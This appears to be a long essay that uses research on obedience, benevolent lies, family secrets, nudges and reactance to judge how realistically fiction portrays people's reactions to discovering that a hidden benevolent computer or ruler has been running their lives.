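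Other researchers had trouble repeating this. Panero and colleagues (2016) pooled data from 792 participants and found no advantage for literary fiction, and Samur, Tops and Koole (2018) found none in four further experiments. In *The effects of reading narrative fiction on social and moral cognition*, Wimmer, Currie and Friend (2022) compared short readings of narrative fiction and two kinds of nonfiction among 340 people and found no differences. In a second experiment, they assigned 104 people to read a whole book over seven days and still found no difference a week later.

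*Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024), the largest synthesis, combined 70 experiments with about 5,600 people who read fiction and 5,500 who did something else. Fiction readers scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, so the average fiction reader outscored about 56% of the comparison group. The advantage over people who read nonfiction was smaller, at 0.10. The benefit was statistically significant only for empathy and for working out mental states, not for knowledge or moral thinking.

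They also analysed 114 studies of people's lifetime reading. Those who had read more fiction did somewhat better on cognitive tests, but the correlation was only 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the differences between people. It also does not show whether reading improves minds or able people read more. Currie, who calls himself a very junior partner in the work, told Ichino in *Conversation with G. Currie* that the gains in the experiments may be only brief priming. He still thought that finding no correlation at all would have looked very bleak for fiction.

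Chang (2026), in *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction*, found a higher average effect of 0.23 standard deviations across 12 studies. But the larger synthesis is safer to rely on, because Chang gives two different counts, five and seven, for the studies published between 2010 and 2015, and notes that recent preregistered studies, with methods fixed in advance, tended to find smaller effects or none.

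Even a large effect would be limited evidence that novelists predict behaviour well, because choosing the right word for the expression in a pair of eyes is a different skill from predicting whether a stranger will smash a machine. A novelist with a perfect score could know how the clerk felt when she opened the file and still be wrong about what she did afterwards. Experiments that compare predictions with behaviour test skill at predicting actions.

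### Predicted and actual defiance

The best-known predictions of defiance come from Stanley Milgram's obedience studies at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock for every mistake, raising the voltage each time to a maximum of 450 volts. The other man was an accomplice, and the shocks were fake. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram reported that 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts.

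Before the experiment, Milgram described the set-up to 14 psychology students and asked how 100 Americans would behave. Their estimates of how many would go to the end ranged from none to three and averaged 1.2. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he reported asking a further 110 people, a mix of psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults, where they themselves would stop. All of them said they would break off, and none expected to go beyond 300 volts. The psychiatrists also predicted that about one person in a thousand would give the strongest shock. Their error suggests that even professional skill in understanding people does not protect against this mistake.

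Critics of the experiments argue that many participants may not have believed the shocks were real. In Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, only 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was in pain, and Perry and colleagues (2020) found in his archive that those who believed were more likely to disobey. Gina Perry's *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) uses his recordings to show that the experimenter often went beyond the script to keep people going. The 65% is also only one of many results. When Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, about 44% of participants obeyed fully.

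Others dispute what the behaviour meant. Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) found that participants refused whenever the experimenter used the line most like an order, "You have no other choice". Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they identified with the scientific project, not because they were submissive. These arguments affect the explanation of why people continued more than the size of the prediction error. Even 44% is hundreds of times the psychiatrists' estimate, although disbelief in the shocks could account for part of the gap.

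Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) avoided shocks in *To Defy or Not to Defy*. An experimenter told 149 students in Amsterdam about a study of sensory deprivation that had made earlier participants panic and hallucinate. He asked them to write a statement persuading fellow students to take part, without mentioning the dangers, and left the room. The students could report the study to a research ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox. The researchers described the same situation to another 138 students and asked what they and the average student at their university would do.

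| What students did or expected | Write the statement | Refuse | Report the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| Actually did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Fewer than a quarter of the students refused or reported the study, although 96% of those who were only asked to imagine it expected to do one or the other. They were more realistic about the average student but still expected 81% to defy the experimenter. A novelist who asks "what would I do?" is therefore using a less accurate method than one who asks what the average person would do.

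The researchers also gave the participants personality tests, and the results barely differed between those who obeyed and those who did not. Only 14 students reported the study, so the researchers could have missed moderate differences. But novels normally explain a revolt by the rebel's character, and this result gives that explanation little support.

Kawakami, Dunn, Karmali and Dovidio (2009) found a similar gap in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*. Non-black participants waited in a room with a black man and a white man, both of whom worked for the researchers. The black man lightly bumped the white man's knee on his way out. Depending on the condition, the white man then said nothing, made a racist remark or used an extreme slur. When participants then chose one of the two men as a partner for a word task, 63% of those who had heard a racist comment chose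 the white man. Of those who had only read about the scene or watched it on video, 17% predicted that they would choose him. They also expected to be much more upset than the people in the room reported being.

Participants who chose him as a partner for a word puzzle didn't necessarily approve of him, and some may have been too stunned to respond. But forecasts tend to leave out ordinary reactions like being too stunned to act. People who imagine a provocation think about the provocation itself and overlook that they would also have a task to finish and strangers they wouldn't want to embarrass.

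People don't always overestimate defiance. Timur Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) cites a survey of East Germans a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Asked whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76% said it had taken them totally by surprise and only 5% said yes. Kuran argues that people hid their opposition to the regime, so each of them underestimated how many others shared it. The laboratory studies asked about one person's act within minutes of a provocation, whereas the revolution spread as people saw others join. A novelist could therefore overestimate how many people would rebel alone on the first day and underestimate how many might join once a crowd had gathered.

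### Panic and aliens

Two other reactions are common in fiction and easier to check. In disaster films, crowds scream, trample one another and abandon the weak. Sociologists have interviewed disaster survivors since the early 1950s and have mostly not found this behavior. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the field, concluded that panic flight is real but rare, and that it tends to occur when people believe they are trapped, see a way out closing and feel alone. Lee Clarke's *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) reviews the following decades of research and reaches much the same conclusion.

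Norris Johnson (1987) studied the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. In police interviews, survivors described people helping one another and staying courteous even as the danger grew, and many looked after the friends and relatives they had come with. Survivors may not admit to having trampled anyone, and the dead cannot testify. But the police were asking about bad behavior and had good reason to record any they heard about.

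Ordinary people share the film-makers' view. Wenger and colleagues (1975), in *It's a Matter of Myths*, found that most of the Delaware residents they surveyed believed panic was a major problem in disasters. Films may have taught them this, as Bostrom's good-story bias would suggest, or film-makers may have believed it already. Either way, a screenwriter who honestly tried to predict a crowd's behaviour would probably predict too much panic, which also makes for a better film.

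On 30 October 1938 Orson Welles broadcast a radio version of *The War of the Worlds* as news bulletins, and newspapers reported nationwide panic. Hadley Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) estimated that about six million people heard the broadcast and at least a million were frightened. Pooley and Socolow (2013) argue in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* that the newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, and that Cantril's figures came from a poll taken weeks later, after the coverage. A ratings service that telephoned 5,000 households during the broadcast found only 2% listening to it. Some listeners were certainly frightened, but few seem to have fled.

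Officials have also worried about how people would react to a real announcement of alien life. A 1960 report that the Brookings Institution prepared for NASA warned that societies sure of their place in the universe had sometimes disintegrated on meeting unfamiliar ones. *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon, Bercovici, Cunningham and Varnum, 2018) reports three studies of such reactions. The first used a computer to compare positive with negative words in news coverage of past discoveries that had raised the possibility of alien life, such as pulsars. In the second, about 500 Americans wrote how they, and people in general, would react to news that scientists had found alien microbes. In the third, about 250 people responded to a real news article, either on possible fossil microbes in a Martian meteorite or on the creation of synthetic life. Positive words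 outnumbered negative ones in all three studies.

This suggests people would react with curiosity and mild pleasure, which few novels about aliens dwell on. It doesn't refute those novels, because they are mostly about visitors with ships, not microbes. Two of the three studies also measured what people wrote when prompted, not what they went on to do. The participants did not predict terror for themselves or others, so people don't expect drama in every unfamiliar situation. They may expect it mainly when the question describes a threat or a wrong, as a story about an exposed ruler always does.

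### From obeying an order to accepting a ruler

If people generally overestimate defiance, even authors who ignored the needs of the story would write too many revolts. The Amsterdam figures allow a rough estimate of how much a reader could learn from such an author's ending. When most students complied, 81% of their peers predicted defiance. Suppose that these authors also predict revolt 81% of the time when most people would not revolt, and 95% of the time (an invented figure) when most people would. A revolt in the story then has a likelihood ratio of 95/81, or about 1.17, and raises an undecided reader's belief that most people would revolt from 50% to 54%. In the worked example, where the need for conflict caused the distortion, that belief rose to 53%.

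An honest prediction of acceptance would be much stronger evidence, since its author has avoided a common mistake. With the same numbers, it lowers the reader's belief that people would reject the ruler from 50% to 21%. Adding more stories helps less than it seems to, because authors who share a mistaken picture of human courage don't make independent predictions, even if they have never read one another.

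The calculation takes its main figure from a study of compliance with a request. Accepting an exposed ruler differs from that in several ways, some of which make defiance more likely and some less. Milgram's participants had an authority standing beside them and only minutes to decide. Full obedience fell to roughly a fifth when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, and to 10% when two apparent fellow participants refused to go on. The clerk has weeks to think, the computer is not physically present, and she can talk to neighbours who have read the same file. These differences should make defiance more common than in the laboratory.

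The ruler has also managed her, whereas Milgram's men were hurting somebody else and the Amsterdam students had nothing of their own at stake. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the urge to win back a freedom that one feels has been taken. Neither experiment gave participants much reason to feel it about their own lives.

On the other hand, obedience in these studies took effort. The participants had to press switches or write a dishonest statement, while the clerk can accept the ruler by doing nothing. She would lose her job and a husband she likes if she revolted, whereas the Amsterdam students could have refused and lost almost nothing. The computer has also treated her well for years, and the participants had no such history with the experimenters.

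These differences make it unsafe to apply any percentage from the laboratory to the city. The tendency to overestimate one's own defiance is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in studies involving shocks, a dishonest statement and a racist remark. In all three, people who only imagined the situation could picture themselves being brave without risking anything, as a novelist can.

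## How people react when they learn they were deceived for their own good

People who only imagine a situation tend to overestimate their own courage, so better evidence comes from the many people who have discovered that somebody lied to help them. Psychologists study this benevolent deception either by staging small lies in experiments and watching what people do when they find out, or by questioning people whose parents or experimenters really misled them. Experiments are better at isolating what turns gratitude into resentment, while real cases show how strong the feelings are and how long they last.

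### A helpful lie about a coin

In the first experiment in *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015), 121 people each played an online coin-toss game with a partner. Only the partner knew how the coin had landed. The partner reported heads or tails, and the participant then guessed. A correct guess paid the partner $2 and the participant nothing, while a wrong guess paid the partner $1.75 and the participant $1. The participant did not know these payoffs. A partner who lied therefore usually gave up 25 cents so that the participant could have a dollar.

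The researchers then revealed all this and gave the participant another dollar, to keep or to pass to the same partner. A dollar passed on would grow to three, which the partner could share equally or keep. Of the participants whose partner had lied, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told the truth. Participants also rated the liars as kinder, even though they knew they had been deceived. Repaying a favour can't fully explain this, because in a second experiment participants only watched somebody lie or tell the truth to another person, and 39% trusted the helpful liar, compared with 21% who trusted the truthful partner.

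The comparison makes lying look better than it should, because the honest partners' truth-telling had left someone else worse off. A later experiment with 974 people separated honesty from kindness. About 71% trusted a partner who had helped by lying, and 66% trusted one who had helped by telling the truth, a difference that could easily be chance. When the partner had been selfish, 22% trusted a liar and 28% trusted a truth-teller. Trust depended mainly on whether the partner had been kind, and lying made little difference. The clerk might likewise give the computer credit for a good job and a good husband, but she would probably have given it as much credit for offering them openly.

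Levine and Schweitzer also tested whether people would believe a helpful liar's next statement. A partner says whether a jar holds an odd or an even amount of money, and profits if the participant believes a false answer. The participant can rely on the answer or give up 50 cents of the possible winnings to check it. Participants first learned how the partner had behaved in four earlier coin games. Only 37% relied on a partner who had told four helpful lies, compared with 57% for a partner who had always told the truth. When other participants instead decided whether to pass money, 57% trusted the liar and 40% trusted the truth-teller.

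So people may trust a helpful liar's intentions but doubt what the liar says. After the exposure, such citizens might let the computer go on assigning jobs but insist on seeing its files. A story that allows only revolt or acceptance cannot easily show that reaction.

### When the liar has to guess

Almost anyone would rather have a dollar than nothing, but a ruler who picks people's careers and husbands has to guess what they want. In *Paternalistic lies*, Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) call lies that rest on such guesses "paternalistic." Paternalism in general means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for their own good.

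Their experiments, reprinted in full in Lupoli's *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018), used a similar coin game, but here the partner gained nothing either way, and a lie only changed which prize the participant received. In some versions the lie brought two lottery tickets instead of one. In others it replaced one prize with another that people in pilot studies had found about equally attractive, and the researchers varied which of the two the lie would bring. They randomly assigned each participant a truthful or a lying partner. Everyone then learned what the partner had done and rated the partner's moral character from 1 to 7.

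| What the partner's message decided | Rating of a truthful partner | Rating of a lying partner |
|---|---|---|
| One lottery ticket or two | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| One lottery ticket or two (later experiment) | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| A safer gamble or a riskier one | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| A McDonald's gift card or a Whole Foods one | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| A chance of $10 today or of $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 |

When the benefit of the lie was plain, liars scored slightly higher than truth-tellers in both comparisons, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the benefit was a matter of taste, liars scored 1.3 to 1.8 points lower than truth-tellers. Participants doubted that these liars had meant well, felt that the lies violated their autonomy, and thought the liars had misjudged what they wanted.

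The last complaint is odd, because participants made it whichever prize they received because of the lie. It fits reactance, a state in which people often like an option less because somebody imposed it.

People may resent a lie even when the liar guesses their preference correctly. Lupoli and colleagues asked 223 people in advance whether they would rather have $10 at once or $30 in three months, and 71% chose to wait. The participants later came to the laboratory, where a partner's true or false message determined which prize they might win. Getting the preferred prize had the largest effect, raising satisfaction from 4.33 to 5.70 on the seven-point scale. But a lie lowered satisfaction by about 0.8 points whether or not people got what they wanted. If this carried over to marriage, which is a large assumption, a clerk who would have chosen the same husband anyway would still be a little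 less pleased with him after reading the file.

People therefore like a lie's result better if it is what they wanted, and they judge the liar more kindly if the liar had good reason to know they would want it. A partner who lied to win somebody a second ticket could be sure the person would want it, unlike a partner who picked the right prize by luck.

Another experiment varied whether the liar knew what the person wanted. It asked 388 people to imagine situations such as a friend recommending a restaurant's salad as her favourite dish when she really preferred the cheeseburger. In one version, the two had already discussed the participant's wish to lose weight. Across three such stories, people rated the liar as more moral when the liar knew the person's wishes (4.54) than when the liar was guessing (3.99). A hidden ruler never openly asks people what they want. It might infer their wishes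 from their records, but nobody seems to have tested whether people accept this in place of being asked.

An exposed ruler would presumably explain itself, as Karellen and the Old Man do. In the coin game, some partners added the note "Just trying to get you the outcome I thought you'd want." The note raised the liar's moral rating from 4.31 to 4.74 but did not reduce the punishment. Participants could punish their partner by cancelling any part of a $10 bonus the partner had a chance of winning, though they didn't get the money themselves. On average, they cancelled $1.97 if the partner had lied and $1.23 if the partner had told the truth, a difference of only about 74 cents.

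The closest experiment to a hidden ruler involved a government official. The 206 participants read that the official had denied rumours of a security threat, and that the news later showed the official had known of it. Half of them also read that the official sincerely believed everyone would be better off not worrying. This raised the official's rating from 3.27 to 3.65, still below the middle of the scale. Real citizens would have even less to go on, because no narrator tells them what an official sincerely believes. A novel can make its readers certain that the computer is kind, which the people living under it cannot be.

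These studies used small sums of money and short stories. The participants who read about Jill and the official were also imagining their own reactions, so they may have misjudged those reactions as badly as the Amsterdam students did.

### When people approve of a lie

*Community standards of deception* (Levine, 2022) helps show which lies people would agree to in advance. It found that people consider a lie ethical, and would want to be told it themselves, when it prevents unnecessary harm, meaning that the truth would hurt the person without helping them learn, grow or change anything.

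Chicago Booth, where Levine works, describes a test in which a manager knows that an employee is about to lose her job, and the employee asks for news on a Friday afternoon. Just under 23% of participants said it was acceptable for the manager to lie. When the employee was getting married the next day, 52% said so. Levine's other examples of acceptable lies include those told to people who are near death or emotionally fragile, and those about things the listener cannot control. One participant would want to be told that a dog had died peacefully in its sleep if a careless driver had killed it.

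Levine also asked different groups to judge lies from the perspective of the liar, the person lied to or an onlooker. A majority in each group approved of lying when the truth would do immediate harm and have little long-term value. She adds that in much other research, liars approve of lies that their targets don't accept.

The clerk's computer does badly by this standard, because although the truth would hurt her, she could use it to look for another job or reconsider her marriage. Asimov's Machines do better because nobody can stop them, so the truth would distress Byerley without giving him any way to act on it. Disturbingly, this means a ruler could make its secrecy look kinder by making itself impossible to resist.

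However, Levine's participants judged a lie that had not yet been exposed. Only people who have learned that they were deceived can say whether the bride would thank her manager after the honeymoon.

### Santa Claus

Santa Claus is a common example for researchers. Parents tell children about a kindly figure who watches their behaviour and rewards it, and almost every child eventually learns the truth.

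Anderson and Prentice (1994), in *Encounter with reality*, interviewed 52 children who no longer believed in Santa Claus and gave their parents a questionnaire. The parents had strongly encouraged the belief. The children had generally worked out the truth on their own at about seven, and mostly reported positive feelings, while their parents reported sadness. The New Republic's *Surprising Academic Data on What Happens When Kids Learn the Truth* presented this as a surprise, which suggests that its writer thought people would expect the children to be more upset. Still, the sample was small, and children may play down their disappointment in front of an adult.

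In *Debunking the Santa Myth* (2024), Candice Mills and colleagues found more unhappiness than earlier research had. They questioned 48 children aged 6 to 15 and asked 383 adults to recall learning that Santa isn't real. About a third of the children and half of the adults reported some negative feelings, which were usually brief. Others were happy or relieved, often because they had solved a puzzle. Adults tended to remember worse feelings if they had learned late, abruptly, or by being told directly, or if their parents had promoted Santa heavily. Most participants still planned to continue the tradition with their own children.

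An article from McGill University reports how children reacted. A third said they had felt sad and one in six said they had felt angry, sometimes for weeks and occasionally for up to a year. One remembered feeling devastated that there was no magic anywhere.

People seem to be angry about the lie as much as the loss. *Telling the truth about Santa Claus*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that some people interviewed by the sociologist Frances Waksler about the trials of childhood felt betrayed by their parents. They said they had never known their parents to lie before. A girl who learned the truth on the way to Sunday school asked on the way home whether God was real. Like the players of the jar game, she had begun to check other things the same people had told her.

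Learning the truth about Father Christmas does not make every child doubt adults in general. The NESS (2018), a sceptics' blog, describes a survey in which 56% of respondents said that believing in Father Christmas had not affected their trust in adults, and 30% said that it had. About 31% of parents admitted to denying the truth when their child asked directly. The survey does not show how much trust the 30% lost or whether they regained it.

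Most children have not learned the truth about Santa Claus from the parents who deceived them. Medical Xpress (2008) reports on the psychologist Serge Larivée's comparison of studies from 1896 and 1979. Close to 25% of children in the earlier study and 40% in the later one heard the truth from their parents, and the rest heard it from other children. A child who pieces the truth together over months, alongside friends, has time to get used to it.

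Children who learn the truth about Santa have little reason to object to the benefit, since the presents keep coming. Many go on to help keep the secret from younger brothers and sisters, which isn't quite revolt or acceptance. But none of them chose a career or a spouse because of Santa, so learning the truth leaves most of their lives unchanged.

### Adoption and donor conception

A family secret about a person's origins affects much more of their life. For decades many adoptive parents, often on professional advice, hid the adoption because they believed this protected the child. Adults who find out late have to revise their family history, and sometimes the medical history they have been giving doctors.

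For *Delaying Adoption Disclosure* (2019), Amanda Baden and colleagues surveyed 254 adult adoptees who had learned of their adoption at ages from early childhood to adulthood. Those who had learned at age three or older reported more distress and less satisfaction with life, even after the researchers accounted for how long they had known. The distress could therefore last long after the discovery. Many said that contact with birth relatives and support from other adoptees had helped.

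Age alone may not have caused the difference. Parents who hide an adoption for thirty years may differ from other parents in many ways, and may have kept other secrets too. Untroubled adoptees also had less reason to answer a survey on the subject, so a volunteer sample can underrepresent people with moderate reactions, just as some novels do.

Research on donor conception has found something similar. Vasanti Jadva, Tabitha Freeman, Wendy Kramer and Susan Golombok (2009) questioned 165 people, aged 13 to 61, whose parents had used donated sperm. Those who learned this later in life reported more negative feelings than those who learned it early. Participants from families with a mother and a father were more likely to be angry with their mothers for lying than with their fathers, and their most common feeling towards their fathers was sympathy. Perhaps they thought the secret had protected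 their fathers by hiding their infertility. If so, they judged each parent by the apparent reason for keeping the secret, even though both had helped keep it, much as Lupoli's participants did with their partners.

All 165 belonged to the Donor Sibling Registry, a website for finding genetic relatives, so the group probably included few people who did not care about their origins. Golombok's team avoided this problem in a British project by recruiting families when the children were babies and following them. Elena Ilioi and colleagues (2017) reported that children in this project who learned of their origins before the age of seven had better family relationships and higher well-being at fourteen. These children had not been deceived for long, so the result fits the view that delay makes an exposure worse. But more open families may also get along better for other reasons.

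In *Childhood's End*, the Overlords wait fifty years to show themselves, and people barely mind. The family studies, however, suggest that delay makes things worse. The Overlords had hidden their appearance, and most people had grown up knowing that they ruled, while the parents had hidden something about the children themselves. Delay may make a surprise about a ruler easier to accept but a surprise about one's own life harder. A clerk who learns at forty that a computer chose her husband resembles the adoptees more than Clarke's citizens.

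The adoptees and donor-conceived people were more likely to be unhappy, or stayed unhappy for longer, than most children who learn the truth about Santa. Their responses were mostly undramatic. They looked for relatives, talked to others in the same position and reconsidered what their parents had told them. Some broke with their families, though they had no system of control to destroy.

### Experiments that mislead their participants

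Psychologists often mislead volunteers about what a study is testing, then tell them the truth at the end in a debriefing. These lies serve research more than the volunteers, so they are only partly benevolent. The volunteers' reactions are still useful here because researchers can question nearly everyone they deceived, including people who didn't mind.

Milgram sent his participants a report on the obedience studies with a questionnaire, and 92% replied. About 84% said they were glad to have taken part, 15% were neutral and just over 1% were sorry, even though they had learned that the screams of the man they thought they were shocking were fake, and that many of them had been willing to go on hurting him.

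The figures probably overstate how well people took being deceived. Milgram was asking about his own experiment, and his report had just explained its importance to science. Participants who had done something upsetting also had a reason to decide it was worthwhile. Gina Perry found that many participants had left the laboratory without learning that the shocks were fake, and some she interviewed decades later were still troubled.

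A broader survey found similar results but more complaints. Stephen Smith and Deborah Richardson (1983) questioned 464 students who had taken part in psychology experiments during one term, and about a fifth reported some harm, such as embarrassment or anger. Yet students who had been deceived enjoyed the research more, and felt they had learned more, than those who had not. Good debriefing seemed to remove most of the bad effects. Deceptive experiments may be more interesting, so the greater enjoyment doesn't necessarily mean that students liked being deceived.

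Debriefing differs from discovery through the clerk's file because the deceiver confesses in person within the hour, gives a reason the participant may agree with, and answers questions. Participants had also agreed to take part and could leave. This evidence suggests that a benevolent ruler that wanted a calm exposure should confess before anyone found out, although one that has already waited twenty years can no longer do so promptly.

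### The ruler is still there afterwards

These deceptions all more or less ended when they were exposed. A parent cannot keep fooling a child who has seen the presents in the wardrobe, and an adoptive mother cannot hide the same adoption twice. By contrast, the clerk's computer can still read her letters of complaint and choose her next job the day after she opens the file, which it may have arranged for her to find. If the computer promised to stop, she would have only its word, and she could not pay 50 cents to check it.

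Parents also start with their children's affection, and their authority ends when the child grows up. Many adoptees love the people who lied to them, which gives them reason both to be hurt and to stay. Citizens might feel something similar towards a ruler that had looked after them for years, or they might feel nothing for a machine and turn against it more easily. Family secrets usually come out one household at a time, whereas a whole city might read the clerk's file on the same morning and discuss it.

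The coin game could at least test whether continuing control affects how people react. After revealing a helpful lie, researchers could tell some participants that the same partner would secretly decide their next five prizes and tell others that the partner had finished. Both groups could then give up part of their winnings to have a random draw replace the partner. If participants paid mainly when the partner's control would continue, the calm reactions of children and research volunteers would be weak evidence of how citizens would treat an exposed ruler. Researchers could also let participants pay less to keep the partner but make it show its reasons.

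## How people react when they learn they were steered or governed without knowing

A government or an employer can often keep steering people after they notice. The mildest form of steering is the nudge, which influences choice by changing how options are presented, without forbidding anything. For example, an employer may enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, because most people keep the default. The employer picks the default for the workers' benefit, and many workers never notice that anyone picked it. This is a weak version of a hidden benevolent ruler, and researchers have run dozens of experiments in which people learn of the nudge.

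### What people say about nudges

*Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2018) concludes from surveys in many countries that citizens approve of nudges. Sunstein is one of the best-known advocates of such policies.

Whether people approve of being steered depends on the method. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States about imaginary policies. Under one, the government would require workplace cafeterias to play background music that unconsciously put people off unhealthy food. Between 31% and 45% of students disliked this, depending on the country, while 6% or fewer disliked green labels on healthy dishes. More than half in each country preferred the labels even if the music would work better. Many students objected to influence that people would not notice,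 though almost none objected to the aim. About half of those who did not oppose the music still worried about manipulation.

Some students would even have given up a savings plan they wanted. The researchers described a plan that saved 8% of a worker's salary each month. They asked one group whether they would join if the government had no part in it, and other groups whether they would stay in if the government made it the default.

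| Country | Would join on their own | Would stay in if the government enrolled them |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 74% | 42–55% |
| Israel | 79% | 68–70% |
| United States | 78% | 60–65% |

Roughly a tenth to a third of the students therefore seem to have turned down a plan they liked because the government had put them in it. But they only imagined the plan, so refusing it had no consequences. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a real American company that enrolled new employees automatically, and found that 86% took part, a far higher share than among earlier recruits who had to sign up. An employer is not a government, and some of the workers probably stayed only because they never got round to leaving, but an exposed ruler would benefit from the same inertia.

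### Telling people about the nudge

People who know about a default mostly follow it anyway. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) served free hot chocolate at a university. When a sign said it came with whipped cream unless customers declined it, everyone took the cream. When customers had to ask for cream, 6% did. When a second sign explained the default and its purpose, 90% took the cream if it was included and 2% if they had to ask.

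Steffel and colleagues argue that knowing about a default doesn't undo its effect because people still compare everything else with it. They think first of reasons to keep what they have, and a switch feels like a loss. The effect weakened only when the researchers asked people to explain why they preferred one option or the other. After reading her file, the clerk would likewise see other careers as losses compared with the one she has, so she might keep her job without having forgiven anybody. Her staying would therefore be weak evidence that she accepted the ruler.

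Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments and found that disclosure rarely weakened a nudge. In one exception, disclosure cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In a few other experiments, it made the nudge stronger. Bruns and colleagues (2018) tested a default with unusually high stakes, under which participants gave €8 of a €10 fee to reduce carbon emissions. Telling them about the default's influence or its purpose made no significant difference.

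These calm reactions may partly reflect the design of the experiments. Most involved imaginary choices or small sums of money. When researchers checked, often no more than half of the participants had understood the disclosure. The researchers were usually also the ones doing the nudging, and online participants depend on researchers for approval and pay, so they had a reason not to protest.

The timing of the disclosure affected people's opinions more than their choices. Steffel and colleagues asked 817 people to imagine a landlord who wanted tenants to choose energy-saving fittings, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. He explained, either before or after they chose, how the format of the choice would influence them. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to deal with him again.

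| The landlord's motive | He explained before the choice | He explained afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the environment | 5.29 | 4.20 |
| Getting a tax break | 4.14 | 3.71 |

The kind landlord lost more by explaining late. He lost nearly all the credit for his good motive and ended up about level with a selfish landlord who had been open from the start. A ruler that relies on its kindness might have the same problem.

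In nearly all of these experiments, the nudger told people about the nudge, which is gentler than being found out. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019), in *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, argue that disclosing a default voluntarily may even strengthen its effect. Michaelsen suspects that people would react worse if they noticed a nudge themselves and concluded that nobody had meant to tell them, which is how the clerk found her file.

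### Resisting what might still change

Reactance, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, could explain why some students refused a savings plan they wanted. In an early experiment, people found a record much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift. Other psychologists found the opposite tendency, rationalization, in which people persuade themselves that what they are stuck with is not so bad.

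*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that people's reaction to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. In the first experiment, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some read nothing else. Others also read that the government would definitely lower the limits. The rest read that it would lower them if a majority of officials voted for the change, which was likely. Compared with students who had read only about safety, those told the change was certain liked the idea more, and those told it was likely liked it less. Both effects came from students who drove often and so had something to lose.

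The second experiment tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on phoning while driving. Those who read that a ban was certain in the United States cared less about phoning at the wheel, while those who read that it might fail cared more, even if the chance of failure was small. For a ban in India, certainty made no clear difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that if nothing can be done, "there's really no point in hitting my head against the wall".

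The groups were small, about 25 to 32 people each, and in the first experiment the resistance to a probable limit fell just short of statistical significance among students as a whole. Both experiments measured opinions about traffic rules, and nobody had to obey or break one. The idea does have some theoretical support. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, report that one general theory of motivation predicts the weakest reactance when winning the freedom back is either very easy or impossible. They add that after more than fifty years psychologists still don't agree on how reactance works.

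Laurin later looked for rationalization outside the laboratory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018), people in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favorably just after it started than just before. In Ontario, she surveyed smokers about a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. After it took effect, they recalled having smoked less in those places than they had reported earlier. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes a third survey, in which 621 Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency slightly better just after his 2017 inauguration than before it, even if they disliked him.

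The smokers' changed memories are the most relevant finding for the case of an exposed ruler. A citizen who learns that a computer chose her career may come to remember that she never much wanted to choose one herself. She would then tell an interviewer that she was content, though some of her contentment would come from having no way out.

If these results carry over, people would more readily accept a ruler that nobody could remove than one that might fall. Writers who want a climax make the ruler beatable, as on Beta III, and so create the conditions in which real people would be most defiant. Nobody can stop Asimov's Machines, and Byerley does nothing. Both endings may be realistic for their circumstances, but a revolt against a beatable ruler is weak evidence of how people would treat a secure one.

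Laurin and colleagues suggest that people might not rationalize even a restriction that is certain to take effect if it were too sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcement that the state would arrange all marriages from now on. The clerk's discovery is very similar, except that her marriage has already taken place and turned out well.

Exposure may also make a ruler look less secure, because people may reason that a ruler that couldn't keep its secret can't be all-powerful. Laurin and colleagues suggest that citizens who had put up with a seemingly permanent regime may turn against it once they learn that similar regimes have fallen. In *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, an advantage that a hidden ruler loses once it is exposed.

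### The price of deciding for oneself

Some people resist because they want to decide for themselves, whatever the result. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) measured this desire in "The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights". A player could keep the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand that right to a partner. She stated the lowest effort from the partner at which she would hand it over. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should have been worth the same to her.

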